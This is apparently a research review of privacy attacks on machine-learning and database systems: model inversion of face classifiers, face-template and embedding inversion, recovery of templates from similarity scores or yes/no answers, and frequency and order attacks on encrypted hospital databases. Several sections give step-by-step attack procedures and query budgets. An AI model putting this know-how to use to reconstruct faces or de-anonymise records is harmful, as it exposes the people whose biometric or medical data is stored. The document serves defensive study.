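An attacker with scores does much worse than one without them. Kahla and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, since the score-based attack they tested did not use a GAN. Having scores can't be a handicap, because the attacker could ignore them.

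The attack needed 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. A service could notice or limit that many requests, but the 2015 attack needed more for a single step from outside. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, also attacked models whose owners had hidden the scores as a defence. They estimated how far records lie from the point where the model's answer changes, and used these distances to produce substitute scores. Rounding or hiding scores therefore slows inversion but does not reliably prevent it.

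### What has the attacker recovered?

Researchers often say that an attack reconstructs training data, whether it produces a typical image of a class, a likeness of a real person or an actual training image.

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and an inversion attack looks for a typical member of one class. If the class is a disease, a typical member need not resemble any patient. Zhang and colleagues attacked a model that sorted chest X-rays into seven classes. A separate classifier put 71% of the resulting images in the intended class, compared with 14% for the 2015 method, which is about the rate expected by chance. The result shows that the attack recovered what the model associates with each disease, which might also appear in a medical textbook, but it is not evidence that anyone's X-ray leaked.

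In face recognition, each class is usually one person, so a typical image of the class resembles that person. Such an image is a privacy problem even if no matching photograph exists, because someone may recognise the person from it. Struppek and colleagues say they aimed to recover characteristic features of the target rather than the original photographs. Their generated images also had far more pixels than the training pictures and included backgrounds that those pictures lacked, so much of the detail must have come from the generator.

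To reconstruct an actual training image, an attacker would also have to match the pose, lighting and expression of a particular photograph, which the success rates above don't measure. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) calls the search for a likeness "recovery" and the search for a specific input "reconstruction". In its reconstruction tests, the attacker has the model's prediction or internal features for that input, which is more information than a name.

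### Do the standard tests overstate success?

Most researchers measure the success of inversion attacks with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the model under attack. An attack counts as successful if the second classifier identifies the reconstructed image as the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, suspected that images that fool one model might also fool the other. They showed Gemini 2.0, a Google model that can interpret images, each reconstructed face beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person.

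The table gives four of the 27 set-ups they tested. "IF-GMI" and "LOMMA" are later refinements of the generator-based attack.

| Attack | Faces used to train the generator | Success by the standard test | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | Photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | Photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | Faces from works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| LOMMA | Photographs from the same collection as the targets | 90.1% | 79.9% |

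No set-up reached 80% by the new measure. The gap was smallest in the last row, where the generator was trained on pictures much like the private ones, and very large where it was trained on art.

A further experiment supports their explanation. The researchers ran the standard test on Plug & Play images that did not look like the target, and it accepted 89% of them, compared with only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers. The false successes therefore occur because the search found images that both classifiers associate with the target for reasons people can't see, not because the test accepts faces too readily in general.

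Gemini's judgements are imperfect too. Four people each examined a sample of 300 reconstructed faces, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the faces that people had judged to be the target, but also 23% of those they had rejected. If true likenesses are rare, these false matches could inflate the result considerably, so even 28% may be too high. The 2015 line-up was much smaller and used easier models, but it tested more directly whether a person could recognise the target.

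Research on defences has the opposite problem. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) point out in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that a low success rate may mean only that the attack was badly suited to the model. Researchers usually test a new defence with the Plug & Play attack at its published settings. Smith and colleagues changed the identity loss, made the steps ten times as large and kept the best result for each model. The table shows the standard measure of success on photographs of actors.

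| Defence | Published settings | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Train only the later layers on private photographs | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |

These figures come from the kind of classifier that Ho and colleagues criticised, so the right-hand column doesn't mean that people would recognise 69% or 87% of the faces. But for at least three of these four models, the attacks also moved the images closer to real photographs of the targets, as measured by a separate face recognition system. The two criticisms are compatible, because researchers have counted many images as likenesses when they weren't, and have also credited defences with stopping attacks that needed only a small adjustment to work.

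### Defences that only mislead the search

A defence can either remove information about people from the model or just make it harder to find. The second kind may fail as soon as someone uses a different method to search for the information.

Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it takes up less memory and runs faster. With steps of 0.1, for example, 0.237 becomes 0.2. A tiny change to a number usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. When Liu and Zhu ran a white-box attack on two quantised palmprint recognition models, the attack received no usable gradient. But an attacker with the parameters could probably replace the rounding with a smooth calculation. Attacks that use only names or scores don't need the target model's gradient.

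Liu and Zhu therefore concentrated on those attacks. They found that the effect of quantisation varied widely with the kind of image and the design of the model, especially at four bits per number. They then developed their own form of quantisation, which sets the precision of each layer and limits how far apart the classes end up. On palmprints, it cut the success rate of a score-based attack from 54% to 26%, while recognition accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. This method was specially designed, so a developer who quantises a model only to save memory should not expect the same protection.

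Misplaced confidence can also hide a model from attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied three defences, including negative label smoothing. Normally, a training label is 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. Negative label smoothing uses slightly more than 1 and slightly less than 0, which pushes the model towards extreme confidence.

In their tests, an ordinary model had an average confidence of 0.42 when it named a person it had never learned to recognise. The average was 0.90 with negative label smoothing, and 0.60 and 0.88 with the other two defences. When the researchers varied the settings of each defence, the versions that were more confident about such people were also harder to attack.

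An inversion attack starts from random faces that the model was not trained on and adjusts them to raise the model's confidence that they show the target. An ordinary model's confidence rises only as the face comes to resemble the target, but a defended model's confidence may approach its maximum while the face still looks like somebody else. The search then stops because it can barely raise the confidence any further.

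To test this explanation, Zhang, Lan and colleagues divided the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to confidence scores. This makes the scores less extreme but never changes which name scores highest. With a large enough constant, the attack's success rate on a defended model rose from under 30% to 84%. The opposite change lowered the success rate on an ordinary model from 90% to 56%. Neither change altered what the model had learned about anyone's face. A white-box attacker holds the model's parameters and can do the same division, so this protection is weak against such an attacker.

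Negative label smoothing also makes the model worse at rejecting strangers. Suppose a building's door camera should admit only enrolled people. At a threshold that accepts 95% of them, the model with negative label smoothing would also accept nearly 98% of strangers, compared with 19% for the ordinary model.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues recommend Mixup instead, a common technique of training a model on blends of two pictures and their labels. On photographs of actors, it reduced the success of Plug & Play from 86% to 11%, lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and did not make the model overconfident about strangers. However, Smith and colleagues had reported a month earlier that Mixup protects much less against an adapted attack. When they changed the attack's settings, success against a Mixup model on celebrity photographs rose from 25.6% to 66.8%, nearly as high as the 69.5%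 that the best attack achieved on an undefended model. The two studies used different photographs for these figures, but the result is a good reason not to rely on Mixup until it has withstood adapted attacks more widely.

### Does privacy conflict with robustness?

A recognition model is robust if small, deliberate changes to a picture don't make it give the wrong name. Attackers can fool many models with changes that people can't see, because the models rely partly on patterns that are invisible to us. A robust model has to rely more on visible features, such as the shape of the face. An inversion attack needs the same features to produce a recognisable likeness.

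Torp and colleagues reported such a conflict in 2026 for three defences. They could predict a model's exposure to inversion from its accuracy on normal and manipulated pictures, with a score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They did not expect this rule to hold for several newer defences, and when Smith and colleagues applied it to a wider set of models, the score fell to 0.32.

Smith and colleagues argue that poor measurement had hidden the pattern. With adapted attacks and a robust classifier as the judge, the score rose to 0.74. For one robust model, the standard classifier recognised the target in 43% of the reconstructed images, while the robust classifier recognised it in 90% of the same images. A score of 0.74 is good evidence of a connection between robustness and exposure, but it doesn't prove that every defence must trade robustness against privacy, and Smith and colleagues leave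 that question open.

*Robust Privacy* seems to suggest the opposite, because it uses robustness as a defence. Its method makes many copies of each picture a user submits, adds random noise to them and returns the name the model gives most often. Small changes to the picture then rarely change the answer. This reduced the success rate of Kahla and colleagues' names-only attack from 73% to 4%. At a milder setting, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the model kept 98.4% accuracy.

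The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the attackers have different access. An outsider who receives only the averaged answer cannot see the small changes that guide the search. Smith and colleagues consider an attacker who holds the parameters and can search the model directly. Adding noise to each query does not stop this attacker, who can run the model without it.

### Extracting memorised text and images

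An attacker who wants a picture from a face classifier has to supply an image generator, because the classifier outputs names and scores. A generative model outputs text or images itself and may reproduce an item from its training data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list training data extraction separately from model inversion and membership inference, but note that the three are related. They cite 2021 work by Carlini and colleagues that reduced extraction to membership inference. The attacker has the model generate many outputs, then works out which were in the training data.

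Extraction can produce a training record itself, including details such as a phone number that no classifier would need to learn, whereas inversion produces at best a likeness, whose quality someone has to judge. Inversion does let the attacker choose a person in advance, while an attacker using extraction may have little control over whose record comes out unless they already know part of it.

The evidence for a leak is also easier to assess. A long, unusual passage that matches a private document word for word is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A short or widely quoted passage is weaker evidence, because the model could have produced it without having seen that document.

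A model can also retain facts about a person without reproducing any document. For example, models named some of Wen and Li's interviewees without searching the web. A search for copied passages would not detect this kind of memorisation, because the facts can appear in the output in new words.

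## Can a face be rebuilt from a stored face template?

Most face recognition systems don't need to keep photographs, because they store a face template for each person, often a list of 512 numbers. A neural network can learn to turn these numbers back into a face, often one that the system matches to the same person. Templates are therefore less private than they look, even though storing them instead of photographs fits the data protection principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need.

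A stolen face template gives an attacker more to work with than the name used to invert a face classifier. The template is a compact description of one particular photograph, so the attacker needs only a program that can turn it back into an image.

### From photograph to decision

A typical system works in four steps:

1. At enrolment, a user provides a photograph. A model turns it into a template, and the system stores the template under the user's name.
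2. When someone later claims to be that user, the system takes a new photograph and computes a new template with the same model.
3. It compares the two templates and calculates a similarity score.
4. It accepts the person if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

Modern systems usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two templates, *a* and *b*. If both have length 1, this is simply

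*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₅₁₂*b*₅₁₂.

The highest possible score is 1, and two strangers usually score close to 0. Suppose templates had only two numbers and a user's stored template was (0.6, 0.8). A new photograph of the user might give (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger with the template (−0.8, 0.6) would score 0.

The operator sets the threshold by deciding how many strangers to let through. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the system accepts one stranger in a thousand, while a high-security system might accept only one in a million. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, estimated the threshold for the one-in-a-million rate at between 0.52 and 0.55 on four open-source models. Even a strict system therefore accepts templates that are far from identical to the stored one. It needs this tolerance because two photographs of the same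 person can differ a lot, but the tolerance also helps an attacker.

### Why is a template not like a password hash?

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Changing one letter of the password gives a completely different hash, but this isn't a problem for the website because a user enters exactly the same characters every time they type the right password.

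Photographs of the same face vary, so a system has to accept a new template that is close but not identical to the enrolled one, as *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) explains. If the system stored an ordinary hash of the template, a small change in the light would lock out the genuine user. A useful template must therefore change only slightly when the photograph changes slightly.

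This regularity also helps the attacker. Because similar templates come from similar faces, a neural network trained on many faces and their templates can estimate the face behind a template that was not in its training data. With a stolen password hash, an attacker can only guess passwords, hash them and look for an exact match, because the hash of a wrong guess doesn't show whether the guess was close.

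### How template inversion works

In a template inversion attack, the attacker has a stolen template and can submit photographs to the model that produced it. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Collect many public photographs of other people. Researchers often use a collection of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr.
2. Submit each photograph to the recognition model and record its template.
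3. Train a second network, the inverter, to take a template and produce the matching photograph.
4. Give the stolen template to the inverter.

The attacker may not need to query the victim's own system. *Do Not Return Similarity* (Tan and Zhou, 2019) reports, from conversations with face recognition engineers, that ten companies supplied over 80% of the mainstream products. An attacker could buy the same software, or download it if the system used an open-source model.

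During training, the inverter adjusts its parameters to reduce several kinds of error. One is the difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt photographs. Another is the difference between the original template *t* and the template *t̂* that the recognition model computes from the rebuilt face. For templates of *d* numbers, this is

(1/*d*) × [(*t*₁ − *t̂*₁)² + … + (*t*_d − *t̂*_d)²].

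The second error matters most for passing the system's check, but reducing it by the usual gradient method requires the recognition model's parameters or a good copy of the model. Some researchers train with this error but describe their attacker as black-box, so their tests may favour the attacker more than a true black-box test would.

Inverters differ mainly in how they generate the face. Some build the image from scratch, while others convert the template into input for a ready-made face generator. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also predicts a description of each facial feature, such as the shape of the eyes, because earlier generators tended to smooth out these details. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) uses separate networks for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another to combine them into a complete image.

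### What counts as success?

The easiest test is whether the rebuilt face matches the photograph that the template came from. Researchers submit the rebuilt face to the attacked model and check whether its score reaches the threshold for a match. A harder test compares the rebuilt face with a different photograph of the same person, perhaps with another expression or hairstyle. To pass this test, the inverter has to capture features that stay the same across photographs of that person.

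An image can still pass both tests by exploiting quirks of one model, as many of the faces that Ho and colleagues examined did. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) therefore counts an inversion as successful only if a different recognition model accepts the face. This requirement also shows whether a thief could use a template from one company to enter another company's system. None of these tests shows that a person would recognise the face.

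### From blurred faces to near-certain matches

According to a summary by Kim and colleagues, the attack that Mai and colleagues published in 2018 already succeeded 95.2% of the time at a false match rate of 0.1%. Most later attacks in the summary succeeded between 94% and 98% of the time at that rate. These figures come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of about 13,000 photographs. Image quality improved more than success rates. Early inverters produced small, blurred faces, but by 2023 researchers were using generators that produced sharp ones 1,024 pixels square.

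The harder tests left more room for improvement. The table shows how often faces rebuilt from LFW templates passed at a false match rate of 0.1%. The templates came from ArcFace, a widely used recognition model. In the last column, a different model, ElasticFace, checked the rebuilt faces.

| Attack | Original photograph | Another photograph | Another photograph, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
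| Adv-StyleGAN3 (2023) | 99.8% | 69.8% | 35.4% |
| MSE-StyleGAN3 (2024) | 98.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| CLIP-FTI | 99.2% | 62.8% | 39.0% |
| LBFTI | 99.9% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

LBFTI's lead over these three attacks exaggerates recent progress, because Shen and colleagues left out a 2024 attack called DSCasConv. Shen, Xia and colleagues later ran DSCasConv on ArcFace templates from the same photographs (*GMoE-FTI*, 2026), and 98.4% of the faces it rebuilt matched another photograph of the person.

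All these attacks did much worse on AgeDB, a collection in which photographs of the same person can be decades apart. Only 33% of the faces LBFTI rebuilt matched another photograph of the same person, and 25% matched when the different model checked them. A template records how someone looked in one picture, so a rebuilt face is less useful for identifying the person at another age.

LBFTI's developers also asked people which of several reconstructions looked most like the original, and 85% of participants chose LBFTI's. This compares the attacks with each other, but it doesn't show that a friend or colleague would recognise the person.

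Keeping secret which model produced a template makes an attacker's task much harder, but it gives less protection than tests of older inverters would suggest. In the GMoE-FTI tests, the researchers trained four older inverters on ArcFace templates, then gave them a template from another model. At a false match rate of 1%, the system accepted only about 1% of the resulting faces, roughly the rate for photographs of strangers. The researchers' own program combines five inverters, each specialising in one family of templates, and estimates how much weight to give each. On six types of template that it had not been trained on, between 25% and 37% of its faces matched the original photograph at the stricter rate of 0.1%, and 15% to 17% matched another photograph of the same person.

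### Recovering a face from scores alone

Some attackers don't need a stolen template, because the system shows them how closely a photo matches the stored template. Tan and Zhou describe a self-service machine at a Chinese border control office that asked users for an ID number, photographed them and displayed the similarity score on its screen. Tan and Zhou consulted five developers. None thought the score was sensitive, and one considered it necessary for setting up the machines.

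Each score gives the attacker one equation for the numbers in the stored template. In the earlier example, the stored template is (0.6, 0.8). If an attacker submits a photograph whose own template is (1, 0), the score is 0.6, the first number. A photograph with the template (0, 1) scores 0.8, the second number. Real photographs don't have such convenient templates, but any two whose templates point in different directions give two equations that the attacker can solve. For a template of 512 numbers, 512 suitable photographs are enough. None of them has to resemble the user, so the attacker can recover the template even if every attempt fails.

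Tan and Zhou then used an inverter to turn the recovered templates into pictures of faces. The recognition model identified about 94% of the faces as the right person.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, avoided calculating the template. Their program starts with an average face and can change it along 1,024 directions, which represent the main ways faces vary. It tries a small random change and its opposite, then moves towards whichever scores higher. Over tens of thousands of queries, the image approaches the target.

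They replaced one photograph in each pair of the same person with a rebuilt face, then tested whether a model could still tell that the pair matched. On LFW, the attacked model judged 99.8% of the pairs correctly, the same as with real photographs. A different model judged 92.2% correctly, compared with 99.2% for real photographs. If the search continued for too long, the attacked model's scores kept rising while the other model's levelled off and could fall, probably because the program was fitting the attacked model's quirks rather than improving the likeness.

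### Does a stricter threshold stop the attack?

A service could notice tens of thousands of queries, or charge too much for them. It could also raise the match threshold until an approximate face no longer passed. Kim and colleagues tested an attack designed to pass a higher threshold with only 100 scores per person.

It works because good recognition models arrange faces in roughly the same pattern. If two people get similar templates from one model, they tend to get similar templates from another. The attacker can therefore use a public model as a map of the target system:

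1. Choose 100 faces that, according to the public model, cover the main ways in which faces differ.
2. Submit them to the target system and record the scores.
3. Use the scores to estimate where the target lies on the public model's map, and correct for known differences between the two models.
4. Use an inverter for the public model to draw a face at that position.

The 100 faces are the same for every target and don't depend on earlier scores, so the queries lack the obvious pattern of a gradual search.

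Amazon's Rekognition service returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. The default threshold is 80, but Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. At 99, the attack succeeded for 92.8% of the people from LFW, while an earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded for 0.3%. The success rate was slightly higher on two other collections. It ranged from 33% to 89% against three open-source models at a false match rate of one in a million.

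One hundred scores can't determine a template's 512 numbers exactly, but an approximate template can be close enough to match. In a separate test where the attacker knew the target model and had a perfect inverter, the estimated templates had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true ones, above the match thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55.

The faces that fooled Rekognition looked unlike their targets, although some scored higher than a second real photograph of the person. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a risk of impersonation, but weak evidence that the scores reveal what someone looks like. The researchers submitted the images directly to the service, whereas an attacker at an airport gate would have to show the face to a camera and get past any check for a live person.

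Hiding the scores would stop outsiders from using this method, but an employee with access to the raw results could still use it. Kim and colleagues also tried the attack on a model designed to arrange faces in a less predictable pattern, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.13% at the one-in-a-million setting. That result is encouraging but doesn't show how well the model would withstand an attack adapted to it.

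### Most attacks start with a leak

Except for the score-based methods, these attacks need a template, which an outsider can get only through a breach. The experiments show how much could be reconstructed from a file of templates, either by a thief or by a company that holds the file lawfully.

Tan and Zhou concluded that a template is as sensitive as the photograph, and asked developers of recognition software to say so in their documentation. A template contains the part of the photograph that identifies the person, although an inverter has to invent other details, such as the background. After a breach, nobody can change their face as they would a password. A rebuilt face may also open other accounts. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could unlock a large share of the smartphones on sale. Organisations should therefore protect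 templates as carefully as photographs.

### Protecting the template itself

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets out three requirements for a protected template:

- Irreversibility. Nobody should be able to recover the original template or face from the protected version by any feasible calculation.
- Unlinkability. Nobody should be able to tell that protected templates in two systems, such as a gym's and a bank's, belong to the same person.
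- Renewability. After a leak, the organisation should be able to cancel the protected template and issue a different one for the same face.

An ordinary template meets none of these three requirements. An inverter can rebuild the face from it, two companies that use the same model store similar templates for the same person, and a new photograph produces nearly the same template.

Some protections transform the template using settings specific to each person. In the PolyProtect scheme, these settings are the coefficients and exponents of polynomials that combine the template's numbers. After a leak, the organisation can choose new settings and reissue the template. But *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) points out that an attacker who collects several protected versions may combine them to approximate the original. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility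 of PolyProtect* (2026) continues work on making the scheme harder to reverse.

### A hash that tolerates small changes

A second family of methods is meant to protect face templates as hashing protects passwords. A fuzzy extractor turns a template into a secret value, and the system stores helper data that lets it reproduce that value from any sufficiently similar template.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a user's template is a single number, 7.3. The system picks a random multiple of 10, say 40, and stores a hash of it. It also stores the difference, 7.3 − 40 = −32.7, as helper data. At the next login the template is 7.6. The system subtracts the helper data to get 40.3, rounds to the nearest multiple of 10 and recovers 40, so the hash matches. A stranger with a template of 15 would get 47.7, which rounds to 50, so the hash doesn't match.

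The stored data doesn't include 7.3, but the helper data narrows the possibilities. Since the secret was a multiple of 10, the template must be 7.3, 17.3, 27.3 or another number in that series. If most people's templates lie between 0 and 20, only two candidates remain. Prabhakar and colleagues found that existing fuzzy extractors for face templates leak in this way because real faces don't produce evenly spread numbers. They trained an inverter on the protected data and recovered faces with a success rate of over 60%. An earlier attack's success rate was as low as 0.8%, which could have made the schemes look safe.

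They propose a replacement, Snapper-FE, which resisted all the attacks they tried. They also prove it secure under stated assumptions about how unpredictable templates are, so the guarantee depends on whether templates of real faces meet them.

Even a perfect fuzzy extractor is vulnerable because of its threshold. A thief who steals everything the system needs to check a face can run that check privately, as often as they like. If the system accepts one stranger in a thousand, the thief can expect to find a face that passes after trying about a thousand. That face would belong to someone other than the account holder, but it might still open the account.

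### Matching templates without decrypting them

With homomorphic encryption, a server can calculate the similarity between two templates while both stay encrypted. *IDFace* (2025) describes such a system, which keeps the decryption key on a separate server. A thief who takes only the encrypted database can't distinguish its contents from random data. Two encryptions of the same template also look unrelated, so the scheme provides unlinkability and renewability.

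Encryption protects the data only if the key is kept separate from it. Prabhakar and colleagues assume a breach that exposes everything the organisation stores, including the key, so encryption offers no protection in their scenario.

Early encrypted systems released the similarity score after each comparison, so attackers could use it in equations, as Tan and Zhou did. Newer ones also calculate the decision under encryption and reveal only whether the face matched. Some smart cards that compare faces on the card itself also reveal only the decision, including the one described in *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025). That card stores 64 or 128 bits per face, which gives an attacker less information to rebuild the face from, but at a false match rate of 0.1% it recognised the right person only about 66% to 71% of the time.

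A yes-or-no answer seems to give an attacker very little to work with. But Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, showed that enough of these answers can reveal the whole template. Their method treats a template as a point in space. The system accepts any point within a distance *T* of the stored template, so the accepted points form a sphere with the target at its centre. The attacker looks for the edge of the sphere:

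1. Submit templates of different people until the system accepts one. At a false match rate of 0.1%, this takes about 1,000 attempts.
2. From the accepted point, move a distance of 2*T* in a random direction. The new point must be outside the sphere.
3. Test the midpoint between the accepted and rejected points. If the system accepts it, the edge is further out, and if not, it is closer in. Repeat this 20 times to locate the edge very precisely.
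4. Find 513 points on the edge in this way, then calculate the centre.

In two dimensions, three points on the edge of a circle determine its centre. A template of 512 numbers has 512 dimensions, so it requires 513 points. The total is about 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 attempts.

The attack never decrypts anything, so stronger encryption wouldn't help. A follow-up paper, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), extended the method to cosine similarity and tested it on two recognition models and two photograph collections. In every setting, the method recovered at least 97.6% of the templates with an error below 1% of the threshold.

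The first of the two papers also turned the recovered templates into faces. The table shows how often these faces passed as a match at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Test of the rebuilt face | ArcFace templates | FaceNet templates |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph, same model | 99.0% | 100% |
| Another photograph, same model | 77.3% | 95.0% |
| Original photograph, different model | 69.0% | 48.6% |
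| Another photograph, different model | 55.0% | 33.6% |

Because the attack recovers the template almost perfectly, the failures come mainly from the step that draws the face.

The attacker has to submit lists of numbers directly, for example by controlling the camera's software, so a visitor in front of the camera can't carry out this attack. The system also has to allow thousands of attempts against one account. The first study didn't run the full encrypted decision process, although encryption that preserves the system's decisions shouldn't affect the result.

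In the second paper, they reduced the number of attempts to about 2,000 by using a face generator to rule out templates that no real face would produce. They report that about 50 well-chosen queries are enough if the system releases scores. Kim and colleagues got only approximate templates from 100 well-chosen scores, so 50 may be enough only for models whose templates vary in relatively few ways.

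They suggest defending against the attack with strict limits on attempts, software that detects someone searching for the edge, and some randomness in the threshold. A limit of ten failed attempts, for example, would stop the attack long before it found one point on the edge. They did not test their attack against systems with such detection.

### Text and DNA

Other embeddings have the same weakness, because they too are useful only if similar inputs get similar lists of numbers. Search tools and chatbots often store an embedding of each document to find passages related to a question. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess a passage from its embedding, then correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the original one. After several rounds of correction, the method recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens (words or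 parts of words) exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from clinical notes.

Genetics researchers have begun to use embeddings of DNA, and an institution might share these with a partner instead of the sequences. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, tested whether this protects the people the DNA came from. They used three models that each convert a stretch of DNA into an embedding, a single list of numbers averaged from the model's internal calculations. For each model, they trained an inverter, which reconstructs DNA from its embedding, on stretches of the public human reference genome.

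The researchers scored each rebuilt stretch by how few single-letter changes, insertions or deletions would correct it, with 1 for a perfect copy. Random guesses scored between 0.34 and 0.44. They then tried to identify individuals among 1,000 people whose genomes are public. The attacker had embeddings of several 25-letter stretches from one person, chosen from places where people commonly differ. The last two columns show how many stretches the attacker needed to name the right person at least 99% of the time.

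| Model | Score on short stretches | Score on 100 letters | Stretches needed, positions known | Stretches needed, positions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 1.00 (15 letters) | 0.67 | 32 | 64 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.98 (10 letters) | 0.68 | 32 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 (10 letters) | 0.51 | 256 | Not reached |

The reconstruction scores alone are weak evidence of a privacy risk, since most stretches of DNA are the same in everyone. The identification test is more informative because it depends on the letters that differ. Even a poor reconstruction can be dangerous. DNABERT-2's rebuilt sequences were full of errors, but small clues from 256 of them were together enough to identify someone when the attacker knew where in the genome the sequences belonged.

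The attack was harder when the stretches were chosen at random. With known positions, it then required 512 stretches for Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2, and 4,096 for DNABERT-2. The attacker also needs the genomes of all 1,000 candidates, and the target must be among them. Such an attacker already has the target's DNA, but learns that the shared embeddings, and any information attached to them, belong to that person.

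## What does an encrypted database reveal without being decrypted?

Encryption at rest stops protecting data when a server decrypts it for a search, and anyone who can read the server's memory at that moment may also be able to take the key. An organisation that rents its database from a cloud provider may therefore want the server to search data without decrypting it, and cryptographers have designed several systems that do this.

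Returning the right rows from an encrypted database reveals something about them to the server. A search for all the patients with a certain diagnosis, for example, reveals that those patients have something in common, even if the diagnosis stays encrypted. *Attack of the week* (2019), a blog post on cryptography, calls this leakage a "(nearly) unavoidable byproduct of an encrypted database that supports queries". A leakage-abuse attack combines the leakage with auxiliary information to work out the data or the searches without the key.

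### Encryption that preserves equality or order

Standard encryption uses fresh randomness each time, so encrypting "asthma" twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts. This hides repeated values, but it also prevents the server from finding them. Deterministic encryption always turns the same value into the same ciphertext under a given key. To find the asthma patients, a hospital encrypts the word "asthma" and the server looks for rows with the same ciphertext. The server can therefore count the rows that share a diagnosis without seeing what it is.

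Order-preserving encryption also gives larger values larger ciphertexts. The server can then sort a column, or find all patients aged 40 to 50, by comparing ciphertexts. The same comparisons reveal to the server the order of the values as well as which ones are equal.

*CryptDB* (Popa, Redfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a database that uses both methods and promises "practical and provable confidentiality" against curious administrators and attackers who exploit software bugs. The database wraps each value in layers of encryption, with standard encryption on the outside. When an application needs to search or sort a column, a trusted program gives the server a key to remove the outer layer from the whole column. Over time, each column keeps only the layers that still allow the application's usual queries. The design became popular with industry because it was nearly as fast as an ordinary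 database and needed few changes to existing software.

Suppose a clinic stores a column of 1,000 diagnoses under deterministic encryption, and the column contains four different ciphertexts. A thief copies the column and looks up how common the clinic's four main diagnoses are among similar patients.

| Ciphertext | Rows | Share of rows | Best match in public statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9F2C | 620 | 62% | High blood pressure (60%) |
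| 41B7 | 250 | 25% | Diabetes (27%) |
| D06E | 90 | 9% | Asthma (10%) |
| 7A83 | 40 | 4% | Epilepsy (3%) |

The thief matches the most common ciphertext to the most common diagnosis, and so on until all 1,000 rows are labeled. This is frequency analysis, which the philosopher al-Kindi described in the ninth century. A longer key wouldn't help, because the thief never tries to find the key. The thief can mislabel diagnoses that are about equally common, because a small difference between the clinic's data and the public statistics can reverse their order.

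With order-preserving encryption, a thief may not even need the statistics. If a column records whether a disease is minor, moderate, major or extreme, and all four levels occur, the thief can match each ciphertext to its level by sorting the four ciphertexts. This sorting attack fails if some levels don't occur, because the thief can't tell which ones are missing.

A cumulative attack deals with the gaps by using both frequency and order. Let *p* be the share of rows with a certain ciphertext, and *P* the share with that ciphertext or a smaller one. Let *q* and *Q* be the same shares for a candidate value in a public dataset. The cost of matching the ciphertext to the value is

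(*p* − *q*)² + (*P* − *Q*)²,

and a standard algorithm finds the set of matches with the lowest total cost. Suppose that 41-year-olds and 58-year-olds each make up 1.2% of a hospital's patients. Frequency alone can't distinguish them. But if 35% of patients are 41 or younger and 55% are 58 or younger, the cumulative shares separate them easily.

### How much of a hospital's records could a thief recover?

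Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, tested these attacks on real patient records from American hospitals. They simulated a thief who had one copy of the encrypted database and never saw a query. The target was 2009 data from the 200 largest hospitals in a national sample, each with about 13,000 to 122,000 patients. For auxiliary information, the thief had the 2004 edition of the same sample, in which fewer than 4% of the hospitals were the same.

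The thief first has to work out which encrypted column is which, because CryptDB also hides the column names. Counting the different ciphertexts in a column often identifies it, since a column with 12 values is probably the month of admission. When several columns had similar numbers of values, the team tried each one and chose the column that fitted the public data best. In all 200 hospitals, this method distinguished the column for sex from the column for whether the patient had died, but it identified the race column in only 152.

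The table shows the share of patients' values that the attacks recovered, and the number of hospitals, out of 200, where they recovered at least that share. The results for deterministic encryption come from a form of frequency analysis that minimises the squared differences between frequencies, and those for order-preserving encryption come from the cumulative attack.

| Attribute | Deterministic encryption | Order-preserving encryption |
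|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying | 100% of patients in 99% of hospitals | 100% in 100% |
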